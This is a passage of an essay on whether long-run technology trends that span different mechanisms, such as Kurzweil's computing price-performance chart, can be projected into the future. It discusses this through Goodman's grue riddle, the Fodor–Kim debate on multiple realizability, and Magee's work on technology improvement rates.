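# Projecting trends that span unrelated technologies

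## Trends drawn across successive technologies

Technological forecasters often plot how the performance or price of some kind of device has changed over the years and then extend the line into the future. Most such lines follow a single technology, but some span several. The price of a calculation, for example, has fallen since about 1900, while engineers have built calculating machines out of motor-driven wheels, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, which work in quite different ways. A trend line that spans different technologies is called a *composite trend* or meta-trend, or an envelope curve if it follows the best device at each date. Forecasters sometimes extend a composite trend past the point at which they expect the current technology to reach its limits, so that the later part of the line describes devices nobody has yet built. Whether the trend's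 past gives any reason to do this is disputed.

### Kurzweil's chart of computing

The best-known composite trend is a chart by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, which appeared in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains that the chart covers 49 famous calculators and computers, beginning with the machines of the 1890 US census. For each machine, it plots the instructions per second that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy against the year. The points climb through the whole century. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* collects several long series compiled by others, including one by the economist William Nordhaus.

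Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, names the five technologies in order. The electromechanical calculator uses electric current to move wheels and counters. The relay is a switch in which an electromagnet pulls a metal contact open or shut. The German Zuse Z3 of 1941 computed with relays, which were slow and broke down easily because they were mechanical, as Coastal Carolina University's *Switches and Gates* explains. The vacuum tube has no moving parts. A small voltage on a metal grid controls a larger current through an evacuated glass bulb. Tubes switched much faster than relays, but they burned out, and the early American computer ENIAC had 17,468 of them. The transistor does the same job inside a piece of solid material, with no vacuum and nothing to heat. At first manufacturers made transistors one at a time and soldered them to boards, which is why historians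 call them discrete. The integrated circuit puts many transistors and their wiring on a single silicon chip.

Each of these technologies has its own *mechanism*, the physical process that produces its performance and sets its limits. A *segment* is the part of the line that one technology produced. A *successor* is a technology that the analyst counts as continuing the line after an earlier one. This is a judgment, because nothing in a transistor marks it as the continuation of a vacuum tube rather than the start of something else.

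An analyst can put a relay machine and a silicon chip on one chart by using a *functional measure*, which measures what a device does for its user, whatever the device is made of. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Our World in Data's *Moore's Law* reports that this number has doubled about every two years for more than half a century. A relay computer has no transistors, so Moore's law cannot be extended to the period before the integrated circuit. Calculations per second per dollar can be compared across both periods because the measure depends only on what the buyer gets. In a talk carried by Stanford eCorner (2009), the speaker defends this choice on the ground that nobody buys transistors, though chip makers may care how many a chip has.

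In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six functional measures of information storage, transmission and processing, not only computing speed. Their storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks, and their transmission series runs from single cables through coaxial to optical ones. They kept only devices that no earlier device had beaten. This avoids the need to track every machine ever sold, but it also means that the plotted line can never fall and that a technology which never set a record does not appear on the chart.

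### How to read the growth

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, rather than equal additions as on an ordinary axis. The investor Steve Jurvetson maintains a later version of Kurzweil's chart, and in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) each mark on the vertical axis is a hundred times the one below it. On an ordinary axis, everything before the last few years would lie flat along the bottom.

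Growth is exponential when the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it doubles every *d* years, its value after *t* years is

y(t) = y(0) × 2^(t/d),

and the logarithm of y then rises by the same amount each year, so that the points lie on a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time *d*. Jurvetson's chart covers an improvement of 10^21 (a one with 21 zeros) in 128 years. That is about 70 doublings, since 2^70 is roughly 10^21, and 128 years divided by 70 gives an average doubling time of about 22 months. An average of this kind uses only the two ends of the line. It would come out the same if all the progress had happened in two bursts with fifty idle years between them.

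The axis also covers so wide a range that large misses look small. On Jurvetson's scale, a machine half a mark below the line has a tenth of the performance the line indicates. That difference may matter a great deal to a forecaster who wants to know what computers will cost in five years.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. In 2001 this was what Kurzweil reported. His 49 machines did not fall on a straight line, even on a logarithmic axis, but on a line that bent upward: speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth, and the formula he fitted to the data was

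log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second for 1900, about one for 1950 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. That is an increase by a factor of about a hundred thousand in the first half of the century and two billion in the second. The curve's doubling time falls from roughly four years in 1900 to a little over two in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

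More than twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil charts the best machines from 1939 to 2023, calls the line roughly straight, and puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. This is a different curve from the one he described earlier. Over twenty years, a quantity grows about a millionfold if it doubles every year, but about 33,000-fold if it doubles every sixteen months. The gap would be wider still if the doubling time had kept shrinking, as the 2001 formula requires.

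Past data are often not enough to show which curve is right. Nagy and colleagues tested their six series and rejected a constant exponential for all of them in favour of a rising growth rate. They could not tell whether the growth followed Kurzweil's double exponential, a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break and steeper after it, or a hyperbolic curve. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time falls steadily to zero at a definite date, so the curve has to fail before then, since no machine can be infinitely fast. The three curves lie close together over the period with data but diverge wildly beyond it. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence for any particular future number, even for someone confident that growth will continue.

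### The segment and the whole line

Single technologies do not usually improve at a steady rate throughout their lives. Kurzweil describes their course as an S-curve: very slow improvement at first, then rapid improvement, then a levelling off as the technology nears its limit. The standard equation for such a curve, which Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies to the growth of knowledge, is

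X′(t) = r × (K − X(t)) × X(t),

where X is the level reached, X′ its rate of growth, K the ceiling and r a constant that governs the speed. While X is far below K the growth is almost exponential. As X approaches K it dies away. A composite trend can keep climbing all the same, if a new S-curve starts its steep stretch about when the old one flattens.

An observer in the middle of a steep stretch therefore cannot easily tell from the curve alone whether a ceiling is near. Knowing how the technology works may help. In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil recalled that engineers made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until the tubes could no longer hold their vacuum. That limit came from how a tube works, and an engineer could have reasoned about it without a chart.

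The trend for a single technology can also have a different slope from the trend across all of them, and a forecaster then has to choose between the two. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats recent estimates that computing per dollar doubles every two to three years as poor guides to the future, and prefers the line that Kurzweil drew through the whole century. Over ten years, doubling every two and a half years gives a factor of 16, while doubling every sixteen months gives a factor of about 180. The short series has the advantage of describing the technology now in use, while the long one has more data, though most of it comes from obsolete machines.

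The boundaries between segments are not always clear. Jurvetson colours the recent points on his chart to show a shift from graphics processors to chips designed specially for neural networks. Both are integrated circuits, so on the definition used here this is a change of design within one segment. Nagy and colleagues report Jurvetson's own warning that people can tell almost any story by selecting segments after the fact.

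### Three forecasts from one chart

People use a composite trend to support three different predictions, and they do not always say which.

The most modest projection is that the present segment of the trend will continue, with integrated circuits getting cheaper per calculation for some years yet. This forecast concerns one technology, so it may need only that technology's record and some knowledge of its limits, and the history of relays and vacuum tubes has little bearing on it.

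A forecaster may also predict that when the present segment of the trend ends, some successor will take over. This claim is bolder but vague, since it sets no date or rate. Kurzweil made it in 2001, when he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he also named optical, DNA and quantum computing among the technologies under research. His prediction that some successor would follow could come true even if all of these failed.

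The most demanding prediction is that the successor will arrive in time and then improve at the rate the trend line requires. Only this prediction yields dated numbers for the period after the successor takes over. Kurzweil's essay predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain (which he estimated at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second) around 2023, and that of the entire human race around 2049. He expected Moore's law to end before either date, so by his own reckoning both predictions depended on a technology that had yet to take over. In 2024, he was still describing the replacement of transistors as a future event. A forecast of when one technology's segment of the line will end can be wrong independently of a forecast of where the line will go.

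Suppose the trend line doubles every sixteen months and the successor technology arrives five years late, with no progress in between. Computers would then be about 13 times worse than projected. The shortfall would also be about 13-fold after ten years if the successor arrived on time but improved at half the expected rate. On Jurvetson's axis, either failure would appear as a dip of little more than half a mark, and someone looking back from the next century might well say that the trend had held.

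The change from tubes to transistors shows what it takes for a successor technology to arrive in time. Transistors date from 1947, and transistor computers began in 1956, according to Columbia University's computing history pages. In the meantime, tube machines such as the IBM 650 of 1953 continued the trend. Transistors had also found uses in radios and other small markets, as Kurzweil noted in the Edge talk, so their slow early development was over by the time computer makers needed them. A successor still in the laboratory when the old technology levels off would be less well placed to continue the trend.

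### In what sense the technologies are unrelated

Composite trends are puzzling because the technologies in them seem unrelated. Relays and transistors, for example, have largely unrelated physical limits. A relay's speed depends on how fast a piece of metal can move, and a transistor has no moving parts. Knowing all the limits of relays in 1940 would not have helped anyone predict how small a transistor could be.

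But the same people often improved successive technologies. IBM built the 650 out of tubes and the later 7090 out of transistors, and Logue's *From Vacuum Tubes to Very Large Scale Integration* recounts one engineer's career at the company through these changes. Many of the buyers stayed too, since they needed calculations done whatever components the computer used, and so did many of those who paid for research. A cause that acts in every segment, such as steady demand or research spending, is a *common driver*, and it could connect segments that share no physics.

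Even the physical differences vary in degree. Relays and electromechanical calculators both depend on moving parts. Discrete transistors and integrated circuits both switch current in a solid, so the main change between them was in how they were made. But Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* places the discrete transistor at the end of an older tradition, because engineers still wired up individual components as they had done with tubes. Among the candidates for the next segment, silicon chips with circuits stacked in layers would keep most of the present mechanism, while computing with DNA would keep almost none of it. "Unrelated" therefore means that the technologies have different physical limits, and leaves open how much else they have in common.

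### Four views

Philosophers call a pattern *projectible* if its observed cases give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. There are currently four views on whether a composite trend is projectible, and on what grounds.

One view is that the trend belongs to the function, cheap calculation, and that the devices are only successive means to it, so the long record is direct evidence about the next device. Others hold that only known causes justify a projection, so a forecaster may extend the line as far as there is reason to think its causes will survive the change of technology. A more empirical view is that one should trust such a line as far as forecasts made in the same way have come true, whatever the explanation for it. The most sceptical view is that the trend reflects the analyst's choices of measure, machines, dates, prices and curve, and that other reasonable choices would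 have produced a different line.

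## Goodman's riddle and categories defined by function

Nagy and colleagues could not tell which of three curves their data followed. More data might decide among those three, but even a perfect record would fit other curves too, because a curve can pass through any set of points and then take any path beyond them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), argued that this difficulty affects every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, however simple, and used the colour of emeralds as his example.

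### Green and grue

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will too, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the man beside him is also one. Yet "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same form. The copper hypothesis is projectible, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about new ones, and Goodman wanted to know what distinguishes it from the hypothesis about sons.

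To show how hard the question is, he made up a word. Pick a time *t*. "Grue" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are green, and to all other things just in case they are blue. Now suppose that it is time *t* and that every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one of them has also been grue. Whatever support the observations give to "all emeralds are green", they seem to give equally to "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses disagree about the next emerald, because an emerald that nobody examined before *t* is grue only if it is blue. (No stone changes colour in this story. On the grue hypothesis, the emeralds still in the ground have been blue all along.)

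By choosing a suitable word, one can make the same observations "support" any prediction. In Goodman's words, "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He told his audience that every word they had heard him say came before the final sentence of the lecture, but that this gave them no reason to expect all his later words to do so. Similarly, every machine on Kurzweil's chart predates the end of the trend, if it has an end, but this is no reason to conclude that all future machines will.

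### Whether a word mentions a time

Goodman argued that whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with. He was answering the objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Call something "bleen" if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Banning every hypothesis that has some equivalent mentioning a particular time or place would also rule out "all grass is green", since it is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

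The philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to save the complaint by asking how one checks whether a word applies. One can see that a stone is green without knowing when anyone first examined it, but not that it is grue, whichever word came first in the language. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that Swinburne's test excludes too much and too little. It counts against the sensible practice of estimating from a random sample how many members of a group were born in France, because "born in France" mentions a particular place. It also allows some absurd predicates, such as a long list of exact descriptions that happens to fit only the sampled objects.

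Goodman answered the riddle in his next lecture by appealing to history. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none. He called this record of use *entrenchment*, and held that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose predicate is better entrenched. Projectibility then depends partly on human practice. This did not trouble Goodman, who thought an inductive rule could be justified only by its agreement with the inferences people are prepared to accept. Others have wanted a stronger justification, and according to Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, no solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years.

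### A trend that stops in 2030

The riddle carries over to trends with little change. Suppose that a functional measure y has doubled every two years since records began. One hypothesis is that it always will:

y(t) = y(0) × 2^(t/2).

Another is that it doubles every two years until 2030 and then stays where it is:

y(t) = y(0) × 2^(min(t, T)/2),

where T is the number of years from the start of the record to 2030, and min(t, T) is the smaller of t and T. For every year before 2030 the two formulas give the same value to the last digit. By 2040 they differ by a factor of 32. The fit cannot favour either.

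Goodman's reversal works here too. Suppose "halts" means doubling every two years until 2030 and staying constant afterwards, and "starts" means staying constant until 2030 and doubling every two years afterwards. Someone with only these two words would have to describe steady doubling as halting until 2030 and starting from then on, which makes it sound like strange behavior.

But forecasters have good reason to think that technologies level off, whereas nobody has any reason to think that the undiscovered emeralds are blue. A stop in 2030 is a crude version of the S-curve, which many sober people accept for single technologies. The S-curve also contains no date, since its growth depends on the level already reached. Kurzweil's 2001 formula contains the year 1900, but it can be rewritten without a date in the same way. If L is the logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000, the formula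 amounts to the rule that L rises each year by about 1.2 per cent of (L + 11). The presence of a date is therefore a poor guide to whether a trend hypothesis is believable. A better guide is whether there is some reason for the growth to change at that point. Engineers had such a reason to expect trouble once their vacuum tubes became too small to hold a vacuum.

Such reasons rest on other generalizations, and the riddle arises for those too. Goodman considered the suggestion that what we know about iron makes it reasonable to generalize about zirconium, because samples of the same material usually agree in whether they conduct electricity. The things on a desk do not usually agree in this, so one conducting paperweight is no evidence about the pencil. He granted this, but asked why we may project "samples of one material agree" and not some artificial rule covering materials and desks together.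 A computing forecaster has two background generalizations, neither of them artificial. One is that technologies level off, and the other is that whenever one computing technology levelled off, another took over. They support different forecasts for the years after 2030. Entrenchment does not obviously favour either, since people have long made predictions in both sets of terms.

Scorzato's solution, which starts from measurement, gives a somewhat firmer result. Checking that a stone is green takes an instrument for colour, and checking that it is grue also takes a clock. Close to time *t*, when the clock reading is slightly uncertain, a single colour reading corresponds to two separate possibilities on the grue scale. Scorzato argues that no direct measurement has a result like that, just as nobody reads a thermometer once and reports "either 20 or 30 degrees". A theory about grue therefore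 needs extra assumptions to connect it with what people can measure. His rule is to discard a theory if some rival is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and clearly better on one count.

The contrast is less sharp for trends, because nobody can check a doubling time without dates. Still, describing steady doubling requires only the intervals between machines, while describing a stop in 2030 requires a particular year. Unless there is a reason to expect a stop in that year, it is an extra assumption that does not improve accuracy, and Scorzato's rule excludes it. If an S-curve fits the last years of a segment more closely than an exponential does, it is more accurate as well as more complex, so the rule excludes neither curve. Scorzato claims only that the rule describes the choices on which scientists broadly agree. He thinks nobody can guarantee that such choices will succeed.

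Thorn and Schurz try to show that projecting green is reliable and projecting grue is not, provided that the sample is random and taking it does not alter the objects' properties. For each possible frequency of an ordinary property in a collection of 10,000 objects, they simulated drawing a sample of 100 objects a million times. Even in the worst case, the frequency in the sample differed from the frequency in the whole collection by less than 0.04 on average. They then used a grue-like property, which sampled objects have if they have the ordinary property and unsampled objects have if they lack it. The error could now be as large as 0.99, because drawing a different sample changes which objects are grue but not which are green.

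This is a good reason to prefer green to grue when one can sample emeralds at random. But forecasters cannot sample computers at random from the whole of history, because they have records only of past machines and are forecasting future ones. Someone who has to act may not need to settle the matter. *Technology and Goodman's Paradox* (2022), which applies grue-like hypotheses to technology, looks for a solution in the practical choices people face. For instance, a company ordering computers this year can ask how badly each order would turn out on either curve, and may find one that is tolerable on both. It could then place that order without knowing what computers will cost in 2040.

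### Relays before one date, tubes after it

The suspicious part of a hypothesis can be the class of things it covers, as well as what it predicts about them. In a footnote, Goodman introduced the term "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. If generalizations about emeroses were projectible, observations of emeralds would be evidence about the colour of roses.

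A composite trend looks somewhat like Goodman's example when it is described by its mechanisms. The chart covers relay machines up to one date, tube machines up to another and transistor machines after that, and the forecaster uses the early machines as evidence about the late ones. If the chart is instead described as tracking the cheapest device that computes, the dates disappear and the subject seems to stay the same. But both descriptions pick out the same machines, and in functional terms the relay machine is what changes over time, from the best buy in the 1930s to an expensive curiosity by the 1950s. So a description that sounds uniform is no evidence that the things it covers behave uniformly.

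"Cheapest device that computes" still differs from "emerose". Goodman could have chosen any flower and any date for the switch from emeralds to roses, whereas the dates on the computing chart came from events, as tube machines overtook relay machines. Nobody had to add transistors to the definition either. A customer in the late 1950s could find the cheapest computer by comparing price lists, and it could be a transistor machine even though nobody had mentioned transistors in 1940. "Cheapest" does involve a comparison with whatever else was on sale at the time, so the phrase would not strictly pass Swinburne's test. But it groups relays with tubes because people used them for the same purpose, and there is no comparable reason to group emeralds with roses. The forecaster needs to know whether technologies that serve the same purpose tend to improve at the same rate.

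### Jade

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar question for decades, because many of them also define mental states by function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be one kind of brain state in mammals and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. A kind is multiply realizable if different physical states can produce it, and those states are its realizers. Jerry Fodor's 1974 paper *Special Sciences* used multiple realizability to defend the independence of psychology. He argued that nobody can translate the laws of psychology into laws of physics, because pain has no single physical counterpart.

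Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if the realizers of pain are so different, there may be no laws about pain. His analogy was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. People had seen millions of pieces of green jade and took "jade is green" to be very well confirmed. If the records showed that every piece was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Every sample would still be an instance of "jade is green", but the samples would not support it in the way that instances support a law.

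Kim explained the problem with an example, given here with machines in place of Kim's letters. Suppose that many relay machines have been getting cheaper, and that this supports "all relay machines get cheaper". The same machines are also instances of "everything that is a relay machine or a DNA computer gets cheaper". If they supported that statement, they would also support its consequence that DNA computers get cheaper, and we would have learned about DNA computers by watching relays. A category can still support projection when it is described using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, and African emeralds are good evidence about the others because emeralds resemble each other in the respects that matter. For minerals, those respects are in the microstructure, which determines their other properties.

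A forecaster who applied this to computing would conclude that relay machines, tube machines and so on each have their own trend, supported by its own evidence, and that computing devices as a whole have none. None of these trends would be evidence about the next technology. Kim says much the same about psychology, which he thinks would break up into separate theories for each kind of creature. A law linking pain to anxiety in humans holds because of how the human brain is wired, so we should not expect it to hold for Martians with different wiring.

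The argument is convincing about physical limits, which do differ from one segment to the next. It is less convincing about rates of improvement, because it assumes that the physical mechanism explains the regularities. That is plausible for the speed of a particular machine. But how fast machines improve from year to year may also depend on factors the segments share, such as demand, which are not determined by how a relay works.

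The computing record is also more varied than the imagined record of jade, in which every sample was jadeite. Suppose jade had turned out to be six minerals, and the first five examined were green. One might reasonably begin to expect the sixth to be green too, if only because people presumably grouped these stones under one name by their appearance. But five is a small sample, and for computing one would need a similar reason to expect a new technology to follow the trend of the earlier ones.

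### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1997), in a second paper called *Special Sciences*, answered that functional kinds can support laws even though the mechanisms that realize them differ. He accused Kim of demanding an answer to an impossible question, "why is there anything except physics?" *Why is there anything except physics?*, an unsigned discussion, reports this exchange. If Fodor is right, scientists may rely on a regularity stated in functional terms before anyone can explain why such different mechanisms all conform to it.

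McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also rejected Kim's conclusion, while others questioned the premise that Kim and Fodor share. Lawrence Shapiro, for example, denied that multiple realization is widespread in nature, according to Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*. The premise is easy to grant for computing, since engineers built computers out of quite different parts. But most of those parts did the same job as on-off switches, so some of what designers knew about arranging switches could still apply when the mechanism changed. This gives more basis for inference from one mechanism to another than there is for inference from jadeite to nephrite.

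Loewer (2009), in a paper also called *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers over whether the independence of such laws means that the world contains laws beyond those of physics, or only that people need functional categories to explain and predict. A forecaster needs only the weaker claim, because a functional regularity is useful for prediction even if physics ultimately accounts for it. The forecaster still needs evidence that the regularity holds.

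It is true by definition that the next computing device will compute. It is nearly true by definition that it will be no worse value than its predecessor, if the analyst plots only record-setting machines, as Nagy and colleagues did. Neither fact gives a rate of improvement. "Computing devices double in value for money every sixteen months" would be a substantive law about a functional kind. Fodor's reply allows for such a law but does not show that there is one. The chart is the main evidence, and in 2001 Kurzweil himself took it to show a doubling time that kept shrinking. So if there is a law here, it is either vaguer, such as that computing keeps getting cheaper, or more complicated than a fixed doubling time.

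### Natural categories and small samples

A *natural* property, as many philosophers use the term, is one whose bearers really resemble each other. Being a piece of copper is a natural property, unlike being a thing on my desk. Thorn and Schurz do not think projection requires natural properties. In their first simulation, even an arbitrary collection of objects was projectible, as long as membership did not depend on which objects were sampled. So the physical variety of computing devices does not by itself make the category unprojectible. But they found that natural categories are safer when the sample is small.

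To test this, Thorn and Schurz generated collections of a million objects, each with a position on four scales and loosely clustered around eight prototypes. They divided the objects into eight categories in two ways. First, they cut one scale into eight equal parts and ignored the other three. Second, they used a standard clustering procedure to group the sampled objects by overall similarity, then assigned every other object to the nearest group. They compared how common each category was in the sample with how common it was in the whole collection, repeating this for 100,000 collections at each of six sample sizes. The categories based on similarity gave smaller errors in small samples, but the advantage shrank as the samples grew. They describe the difference as small but useful to anyone who must often judge from a few cases.

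By physical similarity, relay machines belong in one group and machines built from chips in another. Kurzweil's chart covers only five technologies, but I would be wary of relying heavily on the simulation result as a reason to project each segment separately and distrust the line across them. The simulation was about how common a category is, not how fast anything improves, and it again assumed random sampling. It also took the scales as given, though which similarities matter depends on what one is trying to predict. If the scales measure price, speed and what customers do with the machine, a tube computer of 1955 may well be closer to a transistor computer of 1957 than to ENIAC, and the functional category begins to look like the natural one.

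Fitting the past is therefore never enough to select a curve's continuation. This is as true of a line through integrated circuits alone, and of the colour of emeralds, as of a line that runs from relays to chips. If composite trends could be dismissed just because a curve that stops in 2030 fits equally well, nearly all forecasting could be dismissed for the same reason. The forecaster needs some further reason to prefer one continuation, and on some accounts, such as John Norton's theory of induction, that reason has to come from facts about the particular subject. For computing, the most obvious candidate is that all the devices serve the same purpose, but this would justify projecting the rate only if the purpose helps to determine the rate.

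## The view that the trend belongs to the function

Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the engineer Christopher Magee have argued, in different ways, that the function is what improves and that the devices are just the means people had at the time. This view can support a forecast only if something about the pursuit of cheap calculation stays the same when the device changes.

### The law of accelerating returns

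Kurzweil calls his explanation the law of accelerating returns. He regards technology as an evolutionary process, in which people use the methods developed at one stage to create the next. Progress speeds up because better methods make further improvements easier to find, and because people spend more on developing products as they become better value. Each technology eventually exhausts its potential, but by then people have better tools for developing another.

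For computing, he also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW. He also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because designers use computers in their work, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give

dW/dt = abW, and therefore V(t) = V(0) × e^(abt).

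This is exponential growth, whatever the computers are made of. Its rate is ab, but Kurzweil does not derive a or b, so the model gives the form of the growth but not its rate. Even the form depends on the first assumption. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, V would increase by equal amounts each year, which is far slower than exponential growth. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, since independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects.

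To explain why growth sped up, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which itself grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = bNV. The growth rate of V is then abN, which rises in proportion to spending. These equations yield a double exponential, like the curve he fitted to his 49 machines. But the doubling time of that curve shrinks by a factor of only 3.4 between 1900 and 2000, which under the model means that spending on computation grew only 3.4-fold in a century. It surely grew far more. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes the computer and communication industries as having become the largest on earth. If Kurzweil has the right causes, extra spending must produce much less extra progress than his equations imply.

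### Four possible common drivers

Moravec relies more on history. His chart covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Calculators became about a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, and the computation available at a given cost then rose a millionfold by 1980. Those gains correspond to a doubling about every four years before 1940 and about every two years from 1940 to 1980. Between them, he and Kurzweil mention four causes that might have acted in every segment.

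One possible driver is that engineers use each generation of machines to design the next. They designed the first computers with pencil and paper. In his talk on Edge, Kurzweil said that by then designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. If this driver is important, design should get quicker and progress should speed up, especially where the product is a design tool. The benefit can also carry over to a new mechanism, since a computer made of one kind of switch can help to design another kind. This driver explains the early part of the chart less well, because a mechanical calculator of 1900 probably didn't help much in designing relays.

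Better tools do not determine the growth rate either. Moravec reports that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months, a factor of more than two and a half. But Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reports that the doubling time fell only from two years in the 1970s to 18 months in the 1980s. So faster design may have raised the growth rate, but not in proportion.

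Companies may also set their goals as multiples of what the best machines already do. Moravec says doubling every two years became "an industry given" after the war. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat this pace, and those that fell behind lost business. Shiltsev's *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) uses the same idea to explain exponential progress in many fields. If a team improves performance by m per cent at each step, after n steps it has multiplied performance by (1 + m/100)^n. His main example is the Tevatron, a particle collider. About 30 improvements, averaging 14 per cent each, led to a roughly fiftyfold increase in its luminosity, which determines how often useful collisions occur.

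This is the only one of the four drivers that lets us calculate a growth rate, using the usual size of a step and the time between steps. But setting a goal does not make it achievable. The Tevatron's luminosity doubled about every 1.4 years from 2002 to 2007 and only about every six years after that. Shiltsev says that colliders generally slow down like this once their teams have explored the available ideas. The goal itself also needs explaining, since companies presumably settled on two years because they had found they could manage it. An industry target also doesn't explain the start of Kurzweil's chart, decades before Gordon Moore published his observation in 1965. According to Kurzweil, the IBM scientist Randy Isaac thought Moore's law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil disagrees, partly because the growth is so much older.

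The third driver is research on successors. Kurzweil writes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that pressure for a new technology builds as the old one matures, and research money follows. If so, spending on successors should rise as the current technology slows, and the gaps between segments should be short. Unlike the other drivers, this one addresses when a new technology takes over from the old one.

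Moravec's best evidence comes from the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components with details approaching three micrometres across. Experienced engineers wrote articles warning that progress would soon end because the details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them, random variation in the number of impurity atoms would soon spoil the components, and the chips would produce too much heat. Moravec replies that research laboratories had had solutions for years, but engineers in the field had hardly noticed them because they were busy perfecting established processes. Once the need became acute, companies put enormous resources into the laboratory ideas, and progress sped up.

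This is a good reason to be wary when specialists list the obstacles facing their own technology. But the chips were integrated circuits before and after the crisis, so it all happened within one segment. The transistor, which brought a change of mechanism, fits the account less well. It dates from 1947, and Kurzweil says engineers could no longer shrink tubes by about 1960. The limit on shrinking tubes may have hastened the use of transistors in computers, but it is unlikely to have prompted their invention. So this driver is some reason to expect a successor but no basis for predicting its rate, and research can also fail. Moravec is more confident: "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

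That incentive comes from demand, the fourth driver. If demand set the growth rate, the technologies that receive the most effort should improve fastest. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) cites an earlier comparison of 28 technologies that used patents to measure effort and found no such relation. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) found little relation between improvement rates and numbers of patents across 1,757 technologies, although it estimated most of those rates from patent citations instead of measuring performance directly. The 2020 paper suggests that long-run exponential improvement does not depend on effort.

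I would not go that far, because comparing technologies cannot show what would happen if people stopped paying for all of them. Basnet and Magee also think that more science and invention overall would raise every technology's rate of improvement. Demand may be necessary for improvement to continue, even if it doesn't determine the rate.

### A century of storing, moving and transforming

Magee's earlier work found that trends outside computing also continue through changes of device, as the trend in Kurzweil's chart does. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee grouped devices by whether they store, transport or transform something, regardless of how they work. They had already done this for information, and now did the same for energy, with more than a hundred years of data for each operation. In both fields, improvement was roughly exponential. They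 found no jumps in capability when one technology displaced another on a large scale, and no clear sign of levelling off.

The rates, however, were very different. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 per cent a year, which means doubling about every two to four years. Energy technologies improved by 3 to 13 per cent a year, which means doubling about every six to 23 years. People have wanted cheap energy about as much as cheap calculation, so demand can't explain the difference.

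Koh and Magee explain differences in growth rates by whether devices handle energy or information. Energy devices suffer losses and face limits on their efficiency. Information devices are easier to divide into modules, which engineers can improve without redesigning everything else. If this is right, the function partly determines the growth rate, because information devices would tend to be modular whatever their mechanism. This seems to me the best available reason to think that the rate of improvement, and not only its direction, can persist when the technology changes. But it supports only a rough range of rates, because even within a single operation, such as storage, the rates for energy varied substantially, especially between different types of energy.

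Magee's later work uses a narrower unit. Singh and colleagues define a *technology domain* as a body of inventions that achieve the same function using the same knowledge and scientific principles. They argue that every domain improves exponentially but at its own rate, and call this the Generalized Moore's Law. Their estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8 per cent for some network software. By this definition, relay computers and computers built from chips probably belong to different domains. A composite trend would then combine several domains, which need not improve at the same rate.

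### Basnet and Magee's model of combining ideas

Basnet and Magee wanted to explain both why improvement is exponential and why its rate varies so much. Their model begins with a pool of *operating ideas*, or ideas about how to achieve some useful effect. For example, carrying light along a fibre of dense material is an operating idea. It applies the scientific principle that light can reflect completely inside such a material. Inventors can use the idea in telephone cables, microscopes or fingerprint readers.

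Inventors in the model make new ideas by combining old ones in pairs. At each time step, every idea takes part in one attempt on average, so a pool of N ideas gives N/2 attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability P, and the new ideas join the pool. Hence

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + P/2),

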